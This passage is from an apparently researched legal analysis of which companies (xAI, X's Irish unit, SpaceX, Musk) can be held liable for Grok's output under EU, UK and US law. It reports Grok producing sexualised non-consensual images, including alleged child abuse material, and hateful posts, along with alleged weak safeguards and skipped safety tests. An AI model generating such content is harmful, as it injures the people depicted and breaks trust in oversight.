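The decision also contains evidence about the group's structure in 2025, on which SpaceX and Baltimore's lawyers disagree. X told the Commission that X.AI Corp. and X Corp. became sister companies under X.AI Holdings, which supports SpaceX's version. X also said that XIUC would have exclusive authority over decisions about X in the EU. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's own account that its staff switched off @grok's replies in July 2025.

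The Commission could still bring the developer into the Grok case. It noted that, in competition law, a company left out of a decision may still belong to the economic unit. X Corp., which sits between X Holdings and XIUC, was not an addressee either. Holding a sister company responsible would be harder than holding a parent responsible, though. In *Sumal*, the EU's highest court ruled that a subsidiary has to pay damages for its parent's infringement only if the subsidiary's business has a specific link to that infringement. The Commission argued that it needs no such link to hold a parent responsible for its subsidiary. xAI is below the common parent, so the Commission might need to show a link, but this should be easy for pictures that xAI's own software made.

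Regulators could also address a decision to SpaceX, since the reasoning about parent companies seems to apply to it from February 2026, when it bought xAI. It is less clear that SpaceX should answer for the surge of images in January, before the purchase. Counting SpaceX's turnover would also raise the maximum fine, which the DSA sets at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover.

All of this depends on X.AI Holdings' court challenge, which seeks to annul the decision. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its eight arguments. The company claims that the Commission never designated it as a provider, that owning shares in a provider does not make a company one, and that the competition-law doctrine does not apply under the DSA. It also objects to paying for a period before it existed. This objection looks quite strong on the facts, since the Commission dates some of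 the failures to August 2023. But it would probably only reduce the company's share of the fine, because the decision also covers later months.

The United States has announced that it will support Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted the changes X had proposed to remedy the infringements (Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026)). Neither development settles which company is the provider. If X.AI Holdings wins on that point, XIUC may be the only company the Commission can pursue in the Grok case, although decisions about the chatbot seem to be made in America.

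### The AI Act and the company behind the model

The EU's AI Act applies more directly to xAI. It regulates, among others, the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. xAI is the provider of Grok, so it must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

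Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, in the summer of 2025, and said that the copyright provisions went too far. It must still obey the law on transparency and copyright, and show in some other way that it does.

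The chapter xAI signed commits the company to keeping a safety framework, deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market, and reporting its assessment to the Commission's AI Office. All four risks in xAI's June 2026 framework come from the code's list of risks that every signatory must assess.

Besides those four, the code requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, and its examples include hateful content, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. This weakens the defence that such harms lie outside frontier safety. xAI may conclude that they are not systemic in Grok's case, but after January 2026 it would need a good explanation, and the Commission can question that judgment under the AI Act.

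The timing has protected xAI so far. The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The antisemitic posts came before the duties began, and the surge of sexualised images came after they began but before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

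No case against xAI under these powers seems to have become public in the first four months. Vergnolle's article of 3 December discusses the DSA case and the new ban on "nudification" tools, which undress people in pictures, but mentions no AI Act proceedings over Grok. The omission is weak evidence that there were none, because her subject was the DSA and the Commission can question a company without announcing it.

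The AI Act's prohibitions generally apply to anyone who supplies a forbidden system or uses it in their business, so the nudification ban could apply to X as well as xAI. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules, since the DSA already required X to deal with the risk. Her point about enforcement is fair, but the DSA would not have helped much against the same pictures in Grok's separate app, a case that a ban on the tool itself covers.

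### Personal data in Dublin and London

Data protection law makes the "controller" responsible, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and so is a post under someone's name. Two companies can be controllers, either jointly or for different steps in using the data, so this law is the most likely to apply to both X and xAI.

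In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into XIUC over the use of Europeans' public posts to train AI models, "in particular the Grok Large Language Models". The commission states in its announcement that xAI develops those models, but xAI is not the subject of the inquiry.

This makes sense because XIUC is the controller for X's users in the EU, as Reuters notes, so it was responsible for their posts before anyone trained a model on them. The Irish regulator can ask whether XIUC had a legal basis for letting the posts be used for training, and whether it told users clearly enough. xAI's later use of the posts is a separate question.

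In February 2026 the Irish regulator opened another inquiry into XIUC, over sexualised images that Grok had made and published on X. Ireland leads on such cases for the EU because XIUC has its main European office there. Only companies with such an office benefit from this arrangement. If xAI has none, regulators in other member states could act against it separately, even though Ireland chose to investigate XIUC.

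Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) opened formal investigations on 3 February into both XIUC and X.AI LLC, the company that contracts with Grok's users. The ICO said it would examine "the development and deployment of the Grok services", including whether the safeguards in Grok's design were good enough to prevent harmful altered images.

The ICO's investigation of both companies is a better fit for how @grok works. Training the image tool badly would be a design failure by xAI, while putting an edit button under strangers' photographs is a deployment decision. A company investigated alone could blame the part it did not make, which is the model for XIUC and the button for xAI. The ICO has not said which company it thinks controlled which step, and it may not have known when it started, but naming both allowed it to find out.

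The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to City AM's *ICO opens probe into Elon Musk’s Grok AI over sexualised content*. The ICO said it would not comment further during its investigation.

### Ofcom's case and the gap for standalone chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act is closest to the DSA. It places duties on services where users can come across each other's content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a case against XIUC a week later.

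Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the duties at issue. A provider must assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once aware of it. Intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material are priority categories. The Act also requires a new assessment before any significant change to a service, so XIUC probably had to do one for the edit feature in Britain as well as in the EU. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious and continuing failures, it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

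In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside the duties towards children without making a finding on them. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could, under certain conditions, still see pornography on X, and XIUC fixed the problem. Ofcom wrote that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The investigation into illegal content continued, but after nine months Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. On the day it narrowed the case, Ofcom also warned X that it was still concerned about illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

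xAI has so far stayed outside the case, mostly because of how the Act treats chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it meets three conditions: people interact only with the bot and not with each other, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Even for a chatbot that is covered, the Act doesn't reach everything it makes. If Grok's separate app creates an illegal picture without searching the web, and users cannot share it with each other there, the duties on illegal content do not apply. Ofcom said that it was therefore unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

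The most explicit pictures reportedly came from Grok's app and website, but Ofcom has more power over the milder ones on X.

The Act also leaves unclear whether its duties cover @grok's posts. Those duties concern content from users, and a bot counts as a user only if the platform's provider does not control it, directly or through someone else. If xAI runs @grok independently, the account can be a user, and XIUC has to treat its posts like any other user's. If XIUC controls @grok, the account is not a user, and X might argue that its posts are not user content. If that argument succeeded, the platform would have fewer duties for a bot it controls than for one run independently.

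The Act also covers content that a user makes with an automated tool. A person who tags @grok and asks for a picture fits that description well. Ofcom seems to agree, since it described the Grok account as "being used to create and share" deepfakes. The argument that a user made the content is weaker when @grok adds something nobody asked for, such as a Nazi reference in July 2025.

British law has changed in one respect since the surge. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI, was already an offence. Since 6 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one, as SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) explains. The new offence closes a gap that Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* had pointed out in X's case, but it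 is aimed at the person who makes or requests the image and does not require the company behind a standalone chatbot to assess risks. In February, Ofcom left that question to the government and Parliament, and said that ministers were looking at how to regulate chatbots.

### One picture under four laws

In this example, Marta Keane, again the invented bakery owner, has her shop in Cork. In October 2026 she posts a photograph of herself at the counter. A man in Leeds replies, tags @grok and asks it to show her in transparent underwear. The filters fail to block the request, and @grok posts the edited picture in the thread, where her followers in Ireland and Britain see it.

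xAI is responsible for the model under the AI Act, but a single image would not put it in breach. The AI Office would have to assess whether xAI had considered this kind of harm as a systemic risk and whether its safeguards were adequate. As with xAI's framework, there may also be a dispute over whether the rules cover the image tool.

Under the DSA, X's provider is responsible for the feature that let strangers edit Keane's photograph. The Commission currently considers the provider to be XIUC, its parents and Musk, while X.AI Holdings considers it to be XIUC only. In Britain, XIUC answers to Ofcom. Both cases would also be about whether X had assessed and reduced the risk, with Keane's picture serving only as evidence.

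Under data protection law, XIUC is probably responsible for passing Keane's photograph to the tool and displaying the result, and xAI for processing the photograph in the model. Keane could complain to the Irish regulator, whose inquiries so far concern XIUC. If she lived in Leeds, her regulator would be the ICO, which is already investigating both companies. Of the four laws, this is the only one under which the case would centre on the wrong done to her personally.

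Once XIUC knows the picture has been published, it has to remove it promptly. Under the DSA, a platform is normally not liable for illegal content its users post until it knows about it. It is doubtful whether X could rely on that protection here, because software from its own group made the picture and posted it from an official account. The man in Leeds has committed an offence in Britain by asking for the picture.

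If Grok had posted an antisemitic reply instead of the picture, data protection law would mostly not apply, unless the reply was about an identifiable person. X's duties would depend on whether the words were illegal, which varies between European countries. xAI would still have to consider hateful content under the code.

If the man had made the picture in Grok's app and kept it to himself, XIUC would probably not be involved. xAI would be responsible under data protection law and the AI Act, and Ofcom could do very little. Once he posted the picture on X, XIUC would have to deal with it like any other upload.

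## Which company American states and private claimants sue

Whereas European and British law mostly determines in advance which company must answer to the regulator, American claimants choose whom to sue. In less than a year, their list of targets grew from Grok's developer to include the platform, the parent company and Musk.

### From a letter to xAI to a lawsuit against Musk

In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, formally demanded that x.AI Corp. stop producing the sexualised images and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, intimate images and unfair competition. Arizona opened its own investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*.

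Attorneys general followed with a joint letter on 23 January. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) counts 33 of them, while the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) counts 35. The higher number is probably final, because the list in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* adds Delaware and South Dakota. The attorneys general asked xAI to remove Grok's ability to make such images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content.

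Only the demand about Grok's abilities is clearly a matter for the developer, xAI. X Corp. handles removing posts, suspending accounts and adding a privacy setting. The attorneys general addressed all the demands to xAI because they believed it owned both X and Grok, and the D.C. office told the public that the demand was to X. Sending a letter to the wrong company hardly matters, since the recipient can pass it on to a sister company, but a claimant who sues the wrong company can lose.

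| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Against whom | Main basis | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | California | x.AI Corp. | Laws on sexual images and unfair competition | Investigation; no outcome known by late November |
| 23 January | 35 attorneys general | xAI | Joint letter | Some of them met xAI |
| 23 January | Jane Doe, later four plaintiffs | x.AI Corp. and x.AI LLC | Proposed class action under California law | Continues in California |
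| March | Three Tennessee teenagers | xAI | Sexual images made from their photos | No ruling known |
| 24 March | Baltimore | X Corp., x.AI Corp., x.AI LLC and SpaceX | City consumer protection law | No ruling known |
| 9 June | Devin Kim, a former employee | x.AI Corp. and SpaceX | Retaliation and wrongful dismissal | No ruling known |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon, separately | SpaceX, X Corp. and both SpaceX Super Intelligence companies | State consumer protection laws | Just filed |
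| 1 December | New Mexico | Musk and xAI | State consumer protection law and other claims | Just filed |

All three states that sued had signed the January letter. New Mexico seems to be the first of them to sue Musk personally. Anews also lists him as a defendant in Virginia and Oregon, but Scripps News and The Record name only companies there, as does the full list of defendants in the press.

None of the public suits is about the antisemitic posts of July 2025. Only Kim's suit discusses them, as background to his dismissal. Most hate speech is legal in the United States, so a state would have little to sue over unless the companies had made false claims about it.

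### What each defendant is said to have done

The claims that follow are allegations, and no court has yet tested them against evidence.

xAI's alleged part is the design. In Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), lawyers for the class allege that xAI skipped precautions that its competitors take. It did not filter sexual material out of the training data, they say, or have outside experts try to break its safeguards before release, or properly block harmful requests on X. They also quote a published system prompt under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions set some. Virginia makes a similar argument. It alleges that the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.

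These quotations are good evidence of xAI's general attitude but weaker evidence about @grok, because the file Berger Montague cites is for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, and xAI has kept separate instructions for the account on X. The claimants would need the instructions that @grok received in early January.

New Mexico goes further, alleging that xAI tried to increase Grok's tendency to produce such material when it updated the model, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026). If the state can prove this, the case is about intent rather than carelessness, but proving it would require internal documents or a witness from the training team.

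The claimants disagree about who offered the image tools on X. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), Baltimore divides the work, alleging that X Corp. distributes Grok and hosts its pictures. Jane Doe's lawyers attribute the whole feature to xAI. They allege that xAI added it, that xAI's staff manage Grok's integration with X, and that xAI sells access to Grok through X's subscriptions. They say that 24 December to 8 January, when everyone could make images for free, worked like a free trial. If a court orders the defendants to give up their profits, it will have to find out which company received the subscription money.

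Virginia says that Musk directed the strategy and, according to The Record, that he led a decision to set Grok apart from other chatbots through sexual content. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk, and that the leadership dismissed or ignored them. Baltimore did not sue Musk, but it treats his posts as advertising for both companies. One of his posts was the reply "Perfect" to a picture Grok made of him in a bikini.

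Devin Kim gives a different account of Musk in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). He alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, but that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, did not follow through. Kim says Ba told him and others that "AI safety is useless", and that Musk had to intervene in August 2025 when Ba tried to avoid tests required in Europe. Kim's account is mainly about weapons and racial bias, and he had a reason to see Musk as an ally, since he asked Musk for his job back on the night Ba fired him. Still, the states will have to address this account to show that the careless decisions came from Musk.

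Kim could also help them. He says that in December 2024, after the release of an image model, he complained to Ba and to xAI's safety adviser that safety had too few people and too little support. New Mexico describes warnings of this kind, though Kim does not say he took his to Musk.

Kim contradicts xAI's public explanation of the July posts. He alleges that he had warned Ba beforehand about bias in the model, and that the posts resulted from "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to correct a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. His account supports the view that the model was part of the problem, but it doesn't settle which model was running, because other evidence points to Grok 3.

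SpaceX has the smallest part in these accounts. Baltimore gives it one paragraph of its own, which covers where it is incorporated, who founded it, Musk's influence there and its purchase of xAI. The city then accuses "Defendants" together, without describing a separate act by SpaceX.

### The safety claims

The public suits rely heavily on what the companies told consumers. Baltimore quotes X's rules, in which the company claims "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and allows only consensual adult nudity. It also quotes Linda Yaccarino, then head of X Corp., who told a Senate committee in written testimony in January 2024 that the ban on child exploitation could include computer-generated images. Against xAI, the city cites the acceptable use policy in force since 2 January 2025, which forbids pornographic depictions of a person's likeness.

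The companies can answer that these are rules for users, and that a rule against posting something is not obviously a promise that Grok will not produce it. Baltimore replies that consumers read the rules as an assurance that safeguards exist. That seems right for a phrase like "zero tolerance" and more doubtful for a list of prohibited uses. Maryland law also helps the city, because a statement can be illegal there if it tends to mislead consumers, whether or not it misled anyone.

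Baltimore may not be able to use one of its strongest quotations, which comes from a web page that the city attributes to the defendants. According to the page, sexual deepfakes are "strictly prohibited" in Grok's spicy mode, and the mode does not accept photos of real people. The page is not on xAI's or X's main websites, and many unofficial sites use the names of popular AI tools, so Baltimore would have to prove that one of the defendants published it.

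Virginia can more directly challenge X's January 2026 statements about new limits on editing photos of real people. The state calls these statements false or misleading because people could still make the same images in Grok's separate app and on its website. X could reply that it had announced a change to @grok and had not mentioned the app, so the exact wording of the announcement will matter a good deal.

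### The reply that users were to blame

The developer, by then called SpaceXSI, responded to the November lawsuits with a statement that sexual images of children and explicit images of people who have not consented have no place "on X or in Grok". It said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. It also said that it acts against accounts and notifies the police. In January, Musk had said that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok and that the chatbot refuses illegal requests. New Mexico alleges that Grok supplied users in the state with child abuse material showing real children who live there.

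This reply doesn't fit the first days of January well, when plain requests often worked. A user's breach of the terms may give the company a claim against that user, but it doesn't rebut the consumer claims, because a company that advertised a safeguard it didn't have would still have misled everyone else. Musk's denial is also narrower than the accusations, since a picture of a child can be sexual and illegal without showing nudity.

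### Section 230: whose picture is it?

The companies' main legal defence is likely to be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a user uploads a fake nude made with ordinary software, Section 230 normally protects X Corp. from a claim by the person in the picture. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one picture can have several content providers.

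The claimants argue from what Grok adds to a picture. When a stranger posts a photo and a user types "put her in a transparent bikini", other people have supplied the photo and the instruction, but Grok generates the body in the finished picture. Baltimore therefore alleges that Grok "functions as the creator of these images". The Consumer Federation of America (2026) told law enforcers much the same in January, writing that xAI had chosen to let its bot make such images on command in a public feed.

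The companies can argue that Grok does nothing until a user asks, and that the user requested the very part that does the harm. They can add that the maker of a photo editor isn't the author of everything people do with it. They could cite a 2008 decision about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, in which the federal appeals court for California asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content illegal. The site lost its protection for questions about sex and family status that it required users to answer, but kept it for an open box where users could write what they liked. xAI would compare Grok to that box.

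The comparison is weak for images because the box on Roommates.com displayed the users' own words, while Grok returns a realistic picture that the user did not have and probably could not have made. The phrase "in part" also means that the user's guilt doesn't free the company. The claimants seem to have the better argument, though this is less certain for a lightly edited photo than for one in which Grok invents a naked body.

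Text varies more in where the information comes from. If @grok invents a prison sentence for Marta Keane, the bakery owner, no user supplied the false claim, so the information seems to be the company's. If @grok summarises a thread and repeats a rumour about the sentence that a user posted there, the companies have a real argument that the information was the user's. That argument would apply to only some of the July 2025 replies, because the others did not echo the thread.

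X Corp. has an additional defence. If Grok's pictures are xAI's content, X Corp. can argue that they come from "another" content provider, so the group benefits from the two companies being legally separate. Baltimore's allegation that X Corp. helped develop and operate Grok is therefore important, because X Corp. loses this defence too if it was partly responsible for creating the pictures. The defence would also put the sister companies at odds, since X Corp. would be saying that xAI made the pictures while xAI said that users did.

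xAI has made its own position harder in Colorado, where it is suing to stop a state law on AI discrimination. It claims there that it developed Grok to answer only to "evidence and reason", as quoted in Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists a free speech claim among its six constitutional arguments. A company that says the state is interfering with its speech through Grok will find it awkward to argue elsewhere that Grok's answers are somebody else's. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a publisher can have free speech rights in how it selects other people's material. Opposing lawyers will certainly quote the one against the other.

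The states have mostly tried to avoid the question by suing over the companies' own statements and design. Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025) explains the theory behind New Mexico's earlier case against Meta, which is that Meta chose its own design, so a claim about that design does not depend on other people's content. Baltimore similarly wrote that its claims arise from the defendants' "own deceptive and unfair commercial conduct".

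The theory has worked once on a large scale. The court in New Mexico rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, and in March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 wilful violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*. At $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. The same attorney general is now suing Musk and xAI in Santa Fe under the same act and seeks up to $5,000 per violation. Virginia seeks $2,500 per violation, so 75,000 violations there would bring a penalty of $187.5 million. But these sums depend on what a court counts as one violation, which could be a picture, a misled consumer or a false statement.

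### What judges have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects what Grok generates. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the Tennessee teenagers' case as a possible test. The teenagers reportedly allege that someone used other companies' apps that run on Grok. In that case, X is not involved, and xAI, as the supplier, would have to defend its model.

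The closest ruling about X and AI is *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a federal court in California held that Section 230 protected X when it suspended a user's account, even though an AI system had allegedly chosen the account (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The ruling is of limited use because the software had only selected something a user had made and had not created anything itself.

A procedural ruling may matter more. On 10 August, a federal appeals panel in San Francisco dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against decisions denying it this immunity (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). If a federal judge in California rejects xAI's defence, xAI would therefore ordinarily have to continue the case, including handing over documents, before it could appeal. Those documents could reveal who ran @grok and who received the warnings.

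So far the parties in the private cases have fought mostly over where to hold them. By the summer the class action had four plaintiffs, and xAI wanted a judge in San José to move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI relied on X's terms of service with its users, although X Corp. is not a defendant. Since November 2024, those terms have required users to bring disputes in northern Texas courts. xAI said that the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice of the new terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that one of the three had opened his account in 2009, when the terms contained nothing about future changes.

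The fourth plaintiff's case shows the limits of xAI's approach, because a contract with X's users is a poor reason to send it to Texas. She alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, and her claim concerns only Grok's developer. According to the court filings, the images were never shared on X, and nobody alleges that she uses X.

On 28 September the judge refused to transfer or pause the class action (Konnath 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI has done better against Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who sued in New York over sexual images of herself. xAI sued her in Texas for breaking its terms by suing in New York, and on 20 October a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's case (Clough 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). In July a federal judge in New York had already declined to delay the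 transfer to Texas of what is probably St. Clair's own lawsuit (Mealey's 2026, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*). None of these rulings decides who is responsible for the images, but where a woman has to sue affects her costs and which judges hear her case.

The developer has challenged a Minnesota ban on sexually explicit AI deepfakes. In an early ruling on 4 September, a federal judge refused to block the law, although the US Justice Department had supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

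### When SpaceX or Musk would have to pay

Since SpaceX isn't liable merely because it owns the other companies, a claimant needs another route.

The most direct basis for suing SpaceX is its own conduct. Someone acting for SpaceX would have to have made or approved a decision about Grok that caused the harm. That is close to impossible for the surge of early January, which came before SpaceX bought xAI. The claim is easier to make for images that Grok made later, and Virginia alleges that Grok can still make such images.

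Musk runs both SpaceX and the AI business, which complicates the proof. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who pays for pollution, the Supreme Court said judges should presume that a person with posts in both a parent company and its subsidiary acts for the subsidiary when he makes decisions about its business. An order from Musk about @grok would therefore count as xAI's unless the claimant showed that he gave it for SpaceX.

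A parent company can also be liable if its subsidiary acted as its agent, meaning on the parent's behalf and under its control in the matter at issue. SpaceX's prospectus would help a claimant argue this, because it calls X a distribution engine for the group's AI business. But general control is usually not enough, so the claimant would also want evidence that SpaceX directed how xAI ran its image tools.

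Courts can disregard the legal separation between companies altogether, which American lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The claimant generally has to show that the companies had no real separate existence and that treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Evidence that the companies mixed their bank accounts, or left a subsidiary without enough money to pay foreseeable claims, would help. A shared brand and joint financial reports are weak evidence, because most corporate groups have them. Claimants rarely succeed with this argument against a large company that keeps proper books.

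Finally, SpaceX may have agreed to take on xAI's debts. Kim alleges that SpaceX "has taken on its assets and liabilities", but his complaint cites no document for this. Press reports about the February merger said instead that xAI's liabilities remained in a subsidiary. The reports fit the companies' later behaviour better, since x.AI LLC sued Colorado in its own name in April and an LLC was still signing contracts with Grok's users in October. If the reports are right, a judgment against xAI would reduce the value of SpaceX's investment, but SpaceX would not owe the money.

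SpaceX's prospectus reports a litigation reserve of roughly $530 million, which also doesn't establish which company owes a debt. The reserve is an accounting estimate of probable losses across the group's rocket, satellite, social media and AI businesses. These businesses have plenty of other disputes, so the total doesn't show how much the Grok images are expected to cost.

A state may still want SpaceX as a defendant. Virginia and Oregon are asking for court orders as well as money, and an order that binds the parent company is harder to evade by moving Grok to another subsidiary or renaming the old one.

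New Mexico's claim against Musk doesn't depend on any of these theories, because a company officer can be personally liable for a wrong in which he took part. The state would have to show what he knew and did. His posts prove that he publicised the image tool, but not that anybody had warned him. A recent precedent for suing individuals over a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought over her child's death. A federal judge let claims proceed against the company, its two founders and Google, according to a statement by her side that the Center for Humane Technology published. The ruling did not decide whether anyone was liable.

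### Lawsuits that leave the framework out

Neither the Baltimore complaint nor the Kim complaint mentions xAI's safety framework. According to press accounts, the Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico suits contest promises about safeguards against sexual images and general claims that Grok and X were safe. This is probably a practical choice, because X's rules are short, were written for the public and name the images at issue, while the framework is about weapons and other catastrophes.

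To use the framework in a consumer case, a state would have to find a false factual statement in it that mattered to consumers. The best candidate is xAI's statement that it trains and instructs Grok to follow the basic refusal policy on serious crimes. The state would need training records and the prompts in use at the time to show that this was untrue for sexual images. It would also have to persuade a court that consumers care about a technical document few of them have read. Even a successful claim would apply only to xAI.

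The framework would have been most useful to Kim. When Ba fired him on 15 September 2025, the August version promised to protect employees from retaliation if they reported that xAI was not following it. In July, Kim had proposed stronger tests of biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions, both of which are central to that version. His complaints about racial bias fit it less well. To rely on the promise, he would have to show that xAI fired him for reporting a breach of the framework, but he made his July proposals before the August version existed. California's Labor Code is an easier basis for his case because it protects an employee who reasonably believes he is reporting a violation of the law, whatever xAI has promised.
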